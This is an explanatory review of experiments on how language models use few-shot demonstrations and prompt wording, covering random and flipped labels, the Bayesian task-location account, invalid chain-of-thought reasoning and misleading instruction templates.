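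Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model already associates with its label words emerges as models get larger. PaLM provides the cleanest evidence, because its 8-, 62- and 540-billion-parameter versions had the same training data and procedure. Text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels better than GPT-3 did, but this may not be due to size, because OpenAI had not disclosed how large the newer model was and had also trained it to follow instructions.

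Flipping half the labels in these experiments is equivalent to assigning them at random, and Wei and colleagues considered their GPT-3 results consistent with those of Min and colleagues. In their view, the earlier study had not included models large enough to learn input-label pairings that contradicted their training.

Instruction tuning apparently strengthened PaLM's reliance on the usual meanings of words while also improving its ability to learn new pairings. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did not fall below chance even when every label was flipped. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was 9.6 points more accurate than PaLM of the same size, and almost as accurate as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

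This does not seem true of all instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels better than any base GPT-3 model. Flan-PaLM's training tasks used label words with their usual meanings, which may have made those meanings especially hard to override.

### Changes that accuracy does not show

A model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. Random labels lowered the log likelihood of LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, by 0.51 on SST-2. A drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.57 would lower the log likelihood by the same amount, but a two-class answer would still be correct.

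Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They drew random labels from the training data, which kept the classes in roughly their natural proportions. They recorded results for every number of demonstrations, from none to as many as would fit.

When a model given gold labels did better than guessing, replacing them with random labels almost always made its log likelihood significantly worse. For LLaMA-2-70B, this was true of all nine datasets. Accuracy fell less consistently. Among the Falcon models on SST-2, only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy.

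They gave four reasons why Min and colleagues could have missed the effect. The earlier study did not measure probabilities. Its standard prompt had only 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as more are added. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. Some of its tasks were also so hard for the models that random labels could lower performance only slightly.

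Kossen and colleagues also tested the claim that models cannot learn a new task from a prompt. They collected private messages between two of their members and asked models to identify who wrote each one. These messages could not have been in the training data, so the demonstrations were the only place a model could learn which label went with which writer. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing.

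This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance from random labels, which could also happen because a strange prompt disrupts a model. At least for these models, it contradicts the claim that models do not learn new pairings from a prompt. Min and colleagues had warned that prompting might not work on tasks whose pairing was absent from training, but it worked on this one.

In the same study, models given flipped labels learned to give the reversed answers more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped closing the gap. Telling a model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once it had many demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot overcome the lasting effect of preferences from training. They could not test whether much longer prompts would change this because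 of the models' input limits.

They also disputed Wei and colleagues' claim that small models do not change their predictions when labels are flipped. The disagreement is partly about what counts as following the labels. A model whose accuracy falls to 50% has changed many of its answers, even if it has not learned the reversed task. The studies also used different models and numbers of demonstrations, so neither establishes the size at which models begin to learn from flipped labels.

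In another test, Kossen and colleagues flipped the meaning of the labels partway through the prompt. Once the models had seen equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations, they tended to follow whichever kind came last. Recency therefore affected which pairing of inputs and labels a model learned, as well as which label word it favoured.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Wrong labels still affect more recent small models, but the models often don't learn the reversed task. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compared correct and flipped labels in eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations. QQP is a set of question pairs, some of which are duplicates.

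| Dataset | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Answers following the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two classes) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| AG News (four classes) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| MNLI (three classes) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| QQP (two classes) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On SST-2, flipped labels changed many answers, but the model followed them only about half the time. On AG News, about 35% of its answers matched neither the correct label nor the flipped one, so the wrong labels mostly caused confusion. On QQP, even flipped demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points. The model scored below chance without them, so they may mainly have corrected a bias toward one answer.

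The prompts also told the model to do the original task, for example by asking it to classify a review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG". The flipped demonstrations contradicted that instruction, so the results measure which of the two influenced the model more. The model might have learned the reversed task more readily without the instruction.

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip the meanings of their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both when the two labels differ, so the zero is not evidence for the conclusion. The share of answers that followed the flipped labels is more informative and shows partial learning on SST-2.

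*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could learn flipped labels for financial sentiment but needed many more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona. Eight demonstrations may therefore be too few to show what a model can learn.

A model that loses little performance when given random labels may still be able to learn from labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested Mamba2 and Zamba2, models with about 1.3 and 1.2 billion parameters whose designs differ from GPT-3's. Correct labels gave them only a marginal advantage over random ones. But when the researchers consistently remapped the labels and scored the models on the new mapping, both models learned it on tasks that required understanding a text.

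Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a different kind of corruption by giving all eight demonstrations the same label. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When every demonstration had the label "cat", they correctly classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions, compared with 51–86% when the prompt had equal numbers of both labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dog descriptions rose from 0% to 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog".

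These figures cover only items from the class missing from the prompt, so the loss in overall accuracy is smaller than they suggest. They still show that a prompt can work despite many wrong labels but fail when one label is absent. Sixteen labels drawn at random from two classes will almost always include both, so Min and colleagues' experiment would rarely have produced this failure.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), a study of labelling text with language models, still describes the evidence as mixed, because random labels sometimes have little effect but models can also learn new pairings of inputs and labels. No published experiment appears to have repeated the random-label or flipped-label tests on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how far either result applies to them.

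### Which claim survives

Min and colleagues were right that demonstrations can help without correct labels. This is most likely when a model already knows the task and the label words have their usual meanings. The gain must then come from something else in the demonstrations, such as their inputs, their format or the set of possible answers.

Their broader conclusion, that models do not learn how inputs and labels go together, is wrong for many of the models tested later. Text-davinci-002 had to use the labels in the prompt to follow flipped labels, and the LLaMA models had to use them to identify who wrote private messages. How much a model uses the labels depends on the task, the model and how researchers read its answers.

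This also limits Min and colleagues' suggestion that someone with only unlabelled examples could label them at random and get nearly the benefit of correctly labelled demonstrations. With GPT-J on SST-2, doing so would have reduced accuracy from 75.5% without demonstrations to 53.6%.

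## What did the examples supply if not correct labels?

If demonstrations with wrong labels still improve a model's answers, something else in them must be helping. Min and colleagues looked for it by damaging other parts of the demonstrations one at a time. Their results fit others' earlier proposal that demonstrations mainly show a model which task to do, and that the model learned how to do the task in training. This explains a lot about the models of 2021 and 2022, but the largest of them could also learn from how a prompt paired inputs with labels.

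### Damaging the rest of the demonstration

Min and colleagues ran these tests on nine datasets with GPT-J and MetaICL, the small model with extra training on few-shot prompts. They read the answers with both the direct and channel methods. The table shows what each change might look like in a film-review prompt.

| Change | Possible demonstration | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences as inputs | Input: The council meets on Tuesday. Sentiment: Positive | 3–16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
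| Random English words as labels | Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: lamp | 5–16 points lower with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels | Subpar acting. | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |
| Labels without inputs | Positive | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

The two methods probably differ on random words because the model predicts different things. With the direct method, it must produce a label word, so seeing the possible labels in the examples helps. With the channel method, it is given the label and only has to predict the input.

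Demonstrations kept much of their benefit as long as a label followed each input, even when either the inputs or the labels were replaced with unrelated text. When real label words followed unrelated sentences, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. When random words followed real inputs, GPT-J with the channel method kept 87% and 75%. Performance was significantly worse when the unrelated sentences or random words were left out. Seeing a sequence of pairs presumably leads the model to complete the next pair in the same way.

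Min and colleagues concluded that models can keep up to 95% of the gain from examples with only the inputs or only the label set, as long as the format is right. But the high figures come from the channel method or from a specially trained model. With the direct method, which is how people usually prompt, unrelated inputs and random label words both substantially lowered GPT-J's performance. The paper reports no such tests on GPT-3.

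These tests also combine two effects, because unrelated sentences both remove information about the task and make the prompt look like a different task. In multiple choice, GPT-J with the direct method did significantly worse with unrelated inputs than with no demonstrations, which missing information alone cannot explain.

### Demonstrations as a way to locate a task

Min and colleagues connected their findings to a proposal in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021). Reynolds and McDonell argued that demonstrations often help GPT-3 locate a task it learned in training rather than teach it a new one. Their main example is translation. Ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading ten pairs must already have known the vocabulary and grammar.

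If demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already knows, a good prompt without demonstrations should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The "simple colon" prompt contains only the French text and the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon.

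| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the simple colon prompt, ten demonstrations barely improved the translations. A single demonstration made them worse, apparently because the models treated it as the start of a story that the new sentence should continue. The simple colon prompt without demonstrations beat ten demonstrations in the GPT-3 paper's format only on Curie, although the paper's text does not limit the claim to that model.

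Reynolds and McDonell also compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper, but that comparison is unreliable because it depends on the sizes of Babbage and Curie, which OpenAI had not published. Reynolds and McDonell assumed 6.7 billion parameters for Babbage and 13 billion for Curie, but *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The scores in the table don't depend on this assumption because they all come from the same two models.

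A single translation task is a narrow basis for a claim about few-shot prompting in general. Nobody could learn to translate from ten examples, so the task could not have shown learning even if GPT-3 were capable of it.

### The Bayesian account

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a reason why training on ordinary text would make a model good at locating tasks. Documents tend to keep to one subject and form. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, might give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what sort of document the text comes from. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its concept. The demonstrations in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it and continue the text to match.

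They describe the model's prediction with this formula:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by how probable the prompt is under that concept. The inference is implicit because the model was trained only to predict text and has no separate step for choosing a concept.

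A toy case shows how this could work with wrong labels. Suppose a model can continue "Marie Curie was" in only two ways, with an occupation or a nationality. In its training text, 80% of such continuations are occupations and 20% are nationalities. Once the task is clear, the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9. Without demonstrations, "physicist" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and "Polish" gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the model answers "physicist".

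Now put two demonstrations with swapped labels in front, "Albert Einstein was Indian" and "Mahatma Gandhi was German". A wrong nationality is improbable if the task is to give nationalities, but it is far more improbable if the task is to give occupations:

| | Nationality | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of "Indian" for Einstein | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
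| Probability of "German" for Gandhi | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Product of the three | 0.0000002 | 0.00000000008 |
| Probability of the task given both demonstrations | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

"Polish" now gets 0.9996 × 0.9 = 0.90. Both labels were wrong, but they were enough to change the answer from an occupation to the correct nationality. Correct labels would have been much stronger evidence.

Random English words would not have helped as labels. "Albert Einstein was lamp" is about equally improbable under both tasks, so the model would still answer "physicist". This matches what Min and colleagues found: performance dropped when they used random words as labels with the direct method. Inputs can also be evidence of the task when different tasks come with different kinds of text, which would explain why unrelated sentences hurt performance.

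The account can also explain why some models follow flipped labels. As in the earlier example with odds of a million to one, enough wrong labels can outweigh even a strong expectation that the labels have their usual meaning. A very low starting probability for reversed labels would explain the 2025 finding that a model needed many more demonstrations to learn flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

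This flexibility is also a weakness, because someone who chooses the starting probabilities after seeing the results can explain a model that follows wrong labels as easily as one that ignores them. The account makes a firm prediction only if the starting probabilities come from a source other than the results, such as the training data.

### What the theory assumes and leaves out

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. Their proof covers only demonstrations whose labels come from the correct concept, so the toy case, which uses random labels, extends their idea beyond what they proved.

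The proof has to deal with the fact that a prompt is a strange document. A real biography would not jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model can still find the right concept, θ*, if every rival concept θ satisfies

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side is the difference between the two concepts' predictions, summed over all the tokens in a demonstration. The right side is an upper limit on how much the odd beginnings and the jumps between demonstrations can mislead the model. When the condition holds, the rival concept's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. In the toy case, each demonstration divided the odds on the occupation task by 100. The sum includes input tokens as well as label tokens, so longer inputs make a concept easier to identify.

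The proof also assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on a hidden state and each state depends only on the one before. The model must reproduce the probabilities of that text exactly, the concept must occur in the training text, and the separator between demonstrations must not strongly favour any concept. Human language is not a hidden Markov model, and no real language model fits its training text perfectly.

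The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later theories that relax these assumptions. One of them puts an upper limit of log(N)/τ on the part of the error from identifying the task, where N is the number of possible tasks and τ is the length of the prompt. The limit halves when the prompt length doubles and grows only slowly with the number of tasks.

Xie and colleagues tested their account by training small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Prompting failed when the training text had only one concept, when its tokens followed one another at random, or when the prompts used concepts that had not occurred in training.

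The simulations also produced effects that the theory does not explain. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10–40%, but in the toy case order makes no difference because the probabilities are multiplied together. A 16-layer model also got more of the prompts right than a 12-layer model (84.7% against 81.2%), although both predicted the artificial text equally well. That gap is within the margins of error, though accuracy rose with size in two of the three versions of the experiment that used these models.

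The failure on new concepts is harder to reconcile with real language models. Kossen and colleagues found that LLaMA models could learn a new task from the prompt, identifying who had written private messages. A defender of the account could say that the models had learned a more general concept, such as "similar texts get the same label". That may be true, but then "locating a task" would cover almost anything normally called learning.

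### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues tried to measure the two abilities separately. They define task recognition as identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, without using which label goes with which input. Task learning means picking up a new pairing from the demonstrations. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

| Prompt | Labels in a sentiment task | What it is meant to measure |
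|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in ordinary words | Both abilities |
| Random | Ordinary words, drawn at random | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Correct, but written as 0 and 1 | Task learning |

For the abstract prompts, they also removed every description of the task from the template. They drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for each test item because they had noticed that models associate "0" with negative sentiment. They tested GPT-3, OPT and LLaMA models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

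With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same as the models got larger or the prompts longer, and even the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by around 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 demonstrations, the full-sized GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with numbers for labels as with ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, also improved with more demonstrations but did not match its accuracy with ordinary labels.

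This supports Kossen and colleagues' view that Min and colleagues found little effect of random labels partly because they used short prompts and mostly smaller models. Learning also depended on the task, since with abstract labels, larger models and more demonstrations helped much less in NLI than in sentiment analysis.

Recognition may keep improving as models grow, even though results with random labels stay flat. A large model that can learn from labels will also learn from random ones, which lowers its accuracy. It might recognise tasks better than a small model and still score the same because the random labels hurt it more. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern in the demonstrations to something it learned in training.

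Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked two abilities during training. One is recognizing a familiar task from the examples, and the other is learning a task from them. They found that the two abilities compete, and that the more they competed, the worse the model did at few-shot prompting. When the researchers combined two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

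### Looking inside the models

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked in models' internal states for signs that a model had recognised a task, which accuracy cannot show directly. They gave Llama-2 and other models prompts with paired examples, such as France with Paris and Germany with Berlin. At each layer, they converted the internal state at a label into a ranking of words and checked where the task's name ranked. In this example, "capital" reached first place at layer 17. When they replaced the cities with "foo" and "bar", "capital" dropped far down the ranking.

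By this measure, the eight models recognised sentiment analysis but not sorting questions by type, even when all the labels were correct. On the tasks they recognised, one demonstration helped a lot, further ones added little, and random labels did little harm. On the others, they tended to copy the label of whichever demonstration most resembled the new case. However, the measure depends on picking the right word for each task, so a model might recognise a task without ranking that word highly.

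The circuit that Gao and Gao described in 2026 also looks up the labels of demonstrations that resemble the new case. It works with invented labels because it does not need to identify a familiar task. If a model contains such a circuit, the Bayesian formula may still describe some of its answers, but the model does more than choose among known tasks.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) give a more general reason to be cautious about inferring a model's mechanism from its answers or its training data. They trained small transformers, the same type of model as GPT-3, on artificial documents that state a value several times and later replace it with a new one, stated once. The correct answer is always both the most recent value and the rarest, so a model can succeed by following either cue. All 75 models scored at least 99.9%.

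To see which cue the models used, the researchers edited the documents so that the new value was still the correct answer but was now also the common one. The results depended on the random starting point. Among three models trained on the same kind of documents, the edit lowered the preference for the correct answer in 98%, 48% and 10% of cases. When two cues always coincide in the training data, the data does not determine which one a model will use.

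These models had only 26 million parameters and looked up facts instead of classifying examples, so the study does not directly test the Bayesian account. It does show a limit to what an account based on training data could predict. The edited documents could never have occurred in training, and Xie and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the prompt has some probability of occurring in the training text.

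### Common numbers and rare ones

If demonstrations locate something that a model learned in training, accuracy should depend on how well the model learned it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J. They then compared GPT-J's accuracy on questions whose first number was among the most common 10% of those tested with its accuracy on questions whose first number was among the least common 10%.

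| Task | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition written with "#" | 2 | 7.8% | 18.1 |
| Addition written with "#" | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 |

Two demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy on addition from almost zero to 88%. They may mainly have shown that the answer should be a number. Two examples cannot have taught the model to add, and they probably didn't need to identify the operation, because the question already included the word "plus".

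The multiplication results suggest that the ability the model located was uneven across numbers. GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher when one of the numbers was 24 than when it was 23. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen them often in training. Razeghi and colleagues compare the effect to dataset artifacts, because a test full of common numbers would make the model look better at arithmetic than it is.

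The paper does not claim that frequency causes the gap. Common numbers may also be easier to work with, as 10 and 20 are easy to multiply by. The gap also disappeared on one simple task, converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J got every conversion right.

The questions with "#" are a problem for the Bayesian account. The symbol stands for addition, which the model has to infer from the demonstrations. A single example such as "3 # 4" with the answer 7 rules out multiplication, and 16 examples should leave no doubt. GPT-J could add when the question said "plus", but with 16 demonstrations it got only 26% of the "#" questions right.

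### Worked reasoning that is wrong

In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes worked reasoning. In 2022, two groups corrupted this reasoning to test whether models needed it to be correct.

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) mainly tested the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model solved 10.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the demonstrations gave only answers, and 27.4% when they included reasoning. It still solved 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the demonstrations, so its accuracy depended little on seeing real calculations in them.

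They concluded that the exact symbols mostly don't matter, but the results on two of their four tasks fit this conclusion less well. Replacing every date in the reasoning with the word "DATE" removed more than half of the gain on questions about dates. Using invented names and activities also removed more than half of the gain on questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, pointed out that much of this reasoning was still correct, because the questions had changed along with it. They wrote demonstrations with reasoning that was actually invalid. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. Instead of adding 32 and 42, the invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts a 6 that isn't in the problem, which still gives the right answer,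 39.

The table gives results for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take more than one step to answer. The Bamboogle scores measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 39.4 |
| Reasoning with its parts shuffled | 23.1% | 33.8 |
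| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% | 23.9 |

When the model got a problem right after being prompted with invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it evidently did not learn how to reason from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues think the demonstrations mainly showed the model that its output should be a series of steps, in order, about the question.

Correct reasoning was not essential, but it clearly helped. Their summary, that invalid reasoning achieves over 80–90% of the performance of valid reasoning, understates the difference because it compares total scores, which include the 15.4% of problems the model could already solve without any worked reasoning. On GSM8K, invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain from valid reasoning. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with valid reasoning and 62 with invalid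 reasoning.

The drop to 11.0% in the last row of the table may come partly from wrong answers in the demonstrations and not just from irrelevant reasoning. To make the reasoning irrelevant, the researchers changed the numbers and kept the steps consistent with them, so the final answers no longer fitted the questions.

What a model already knew also mattered here. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to similar tasks, was hardly affected by any of these changes. Models that reason step by step without needing examples would probably also depend less on the reasoning in their demonstrations.

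### Is locating a task a shortcut?

Superficial cues have no bearing on whether an answer is right, but the set of labels in a prompt does. "Polish" correctly completes "Marie Curie was" if the task is to give nationalities, but not if it is to give occupations. A person would also look at the other answers in the prompt to see what sort of answer to give. Using the labels, inputs and format to identify a task is therefore not in itself a shortcut.

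A model relies on a superficial cue when it settles on a familiar task that the demonstrations contradict. If one label in 16 is wrong, it is probably a mistake by the person who wrote the prompt, and it makes sense to ignore it. But if the favourable and unfavourable labels are swapped on all 16 reviews, the prompt defines a different task. A model that still answers in the usual way is relying on the normal meaning of the label words, which no longer determines the right answer.

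If the frequency of a number in the training text affects accuracy, it is a superficial cue, because the product of 23 and 18 is 414 regardless of how often people write about 23.

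## Did the wording of the prompt matter, and did it have to make sense?

The wording of a prompt mattered, but often not because of what it meant. Unlike demonstrations, an instruction states the task, so a model that understood instructions as people do should do well with a clear one and badly with one that describes a different task. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* and found that models often did about as well with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. Other experiments found that trivial changes in layout, such as adding a colon, could change accuracy by dozens of points.

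### Five kinds of instruction

Webson and Pavlick start from how a person would learn NLI. Suppose someone sees two sentences, one reporting that a search has found no weapons so far and the other that it has found some. They have to answer 0 or 1, and they get a reward for each correct answer. They would need many attempts to work out what the rewards are for. If they were told to judge whether the second sentence must be true, given the first, they would need few examples or none. If instructions help models for the same reason, a model should learn faster from examples that come with a good instruction than from the same examples with a bad one.

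They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories and tested them mainly on RTE, a two-class NLI dataset. The answer was always "yes" or "no".

| Category | Example of a template |
|---|---|
| Instructive | *premise* Are we justified in saying that "*hypothesis*"? |
| Moderately misleading | *premise* Can that be paraphrased as: "*hypothesis*"? |
| Extremely misleading | *premise* Is this a sports news? *hypothesis* |
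| Irrelevant | *premise* Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "*hypothesis*"? |
| Empty | *premise* *hypothesis* |

The eight models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. Seven of them learned by prompt-based fine-tuning, on up to 256 examples written in the template. These were ALBERT (a small model that fills in blanks), three sizes of Google's T5, and three instruction-tuned versions of T5, called T0 (in two sizes) and T0++. The T0 models had been trained on dozens of other tasks, but not on NLI. The eighth model, GPT-3, learned from 16 demonstrations in its prompt, the most that would fit.

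The table shows the median accuracy of five of the models on RTE, each with 16 examples. Giving every pair the same answer scores about 53% at best.

| Model (parameters) | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (0.2 billion) | 67.0 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| T5 (11 billion) | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
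| T0++ (11 billion) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

Models did far worse with empty templates than with the rest. Misleading templates had no consistent effect. ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading ones, T0 did worse with the extremely misleading ones, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 did about equally badly with both.

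Webson and Pavlick report no practical difference between irrelevant and instructive templates for any model, at any number of examples. This is a fair summary for ALBERT and the T0 models, but less so for the 3-billion-parameter T5, which reached a median of 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones after training on 128 examples. The difference was not statistically significant across all the training sizes, but a five-point gap may not be negligible.

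### What the GPT-3 result can show

Of these models, only GPT-3 bears directly on few-shot prompting, and its result is the least certain. Webson and Pavlick ran each template only once because of cost and OpenAI's usage limits. The ten instructive templates averaged 64.7% and the five irrelevant ones 62.6%. Given the variation within each group, the standard error of that 2.1-point difference is about 2 points. The result is compatible with instructions making no difference, but also with a proper instruction adding about six points, which would be a large part of GPT-3's gain over guessing.

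The comparison between instructive and misleading templates has the same problem. According to the paper's text, every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but its summary of the significance tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5.

Demonstrations also make an instruction partly redundant. GPT-3's prompt repeated the template around each of the 16 demonstrations, followed by the correct answer. A person who read "Can that be paraphrased as" 16 times would notice that the answer was often "yes" for sentences that were not paraphrases, and would probably trust the answers over the question. In one set of 30 training examples, Webson and Pavlick counted 17 entailments and only one paraphrase. Fine-tuning weakens the instruction further, because the same words accompany every example and the model's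 parameters can adapt to them whatever they mean.

Testing models without examples is therefore a better way to find out whether instructions matter, but most models could not do the task this way. GPT-3 scored only slightly above chance. Webson and Pavlick could reproduce its published zero-shot result only with the exact wording in the GPT-3 paper. Every other wording they tried, including proper instructions, gave accuracy no better than guessing. They suspected that Brown and colleagues had chosen that wording very carefully, the kind of hidden tuning that Perez and colleagues objected to.

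### Zero-shot results with T0

Only the T0 models did well enough without examples for their results to show much about the effect of instructions. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with moderately or extremely misleading instructions as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did worse with irrelevant or extremely misleading instructions, but not with moderately misleading ones.

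T0++, which had trained on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy was significantly higher with proper instructions than with each of the other four categories. Yet when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, T0++ got 78% of the NLI answers right, the same as when the template used "Are we justified in saying" followed by the hypothesis. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the template had a remark about inflections being annoying instead of an instruction.

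The two findings about T0++ are consistent. On average it did better with instructions that made sense, so their meaning had some influence, but it sometimes did NLI even when the prompt clearly asked for something else. Webson and Pavlick chose the 78% figure because it was extreme, and they argue that even one such case is troubling in a model that people expect to follow instructions.

### Punctuation in place of an instruction

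The punctuation in the irrelevant templates may have given the models a useful hint. Webson and Pavlick had put the hypothesis in quotation marks followed by a question mark, to match the instructive templates. When they removed these marks from the irrelevant templates, the accuracy of ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0 dropped substantially. Removing them from the instructive templates made no significant difference to either model.

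This makes sense if the punctuation conveyed some of what an instruction would. A passage followed by a quoted claim and a question mark looks like a question about whether the claim is true, even with a sentence about zoning in between. The allowed answers, "yes" and "no", also suggest that reading.

Missing punctuation may also partly explain the poor results with empty templates. Schick and Schütze's NLI templates had no instruction either, only a blank between the two sentences and some punctuation. ALBERT learned as fast with them as with proper instructions, but it learned poorly from the same templates without the punctuation.

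Sentence order also mattered. ALBERT did better with the blank first, then the hypothesis, then the premise, than with most empty templates. Swapping the hypothesis and premise made this the worst empty template. Punctuation cannot explain that difference, and it did not affect all models in the same way. Removing punctuation from the irrelevant templates did not hurt T5's performance, and removing it from the instructive ones improved performance with 32 or 64 examples.

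### Label words

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template fixed and changed the label words, using 13 pairs in four categories:

| Category | Examples (entailment, no entailment) |
|---|---|
| Yes and no | yes, no |
| Similar in meaning | true, false; agree, disagree; good, bad |
| Arbitrary | cat, dog; she, he; B, C |
| Reversed | no, yes; false, true; negative, positive |

Changing the label words had a much larger effect than changing the instruction. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence than when the words had their usual meanings. With the same number of examples, instructive and moderately misleading templates differed by about five points. T0 also learned fastest with "yes" and "no" and much more slowly with arbitrary or reversed words.

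The researchers saw this as partly good news, because a model that has learned what "yes" means should do worse on the reversed version. It also fits the results of tests with flipped demonstration labels, which many models had difficulty learning.

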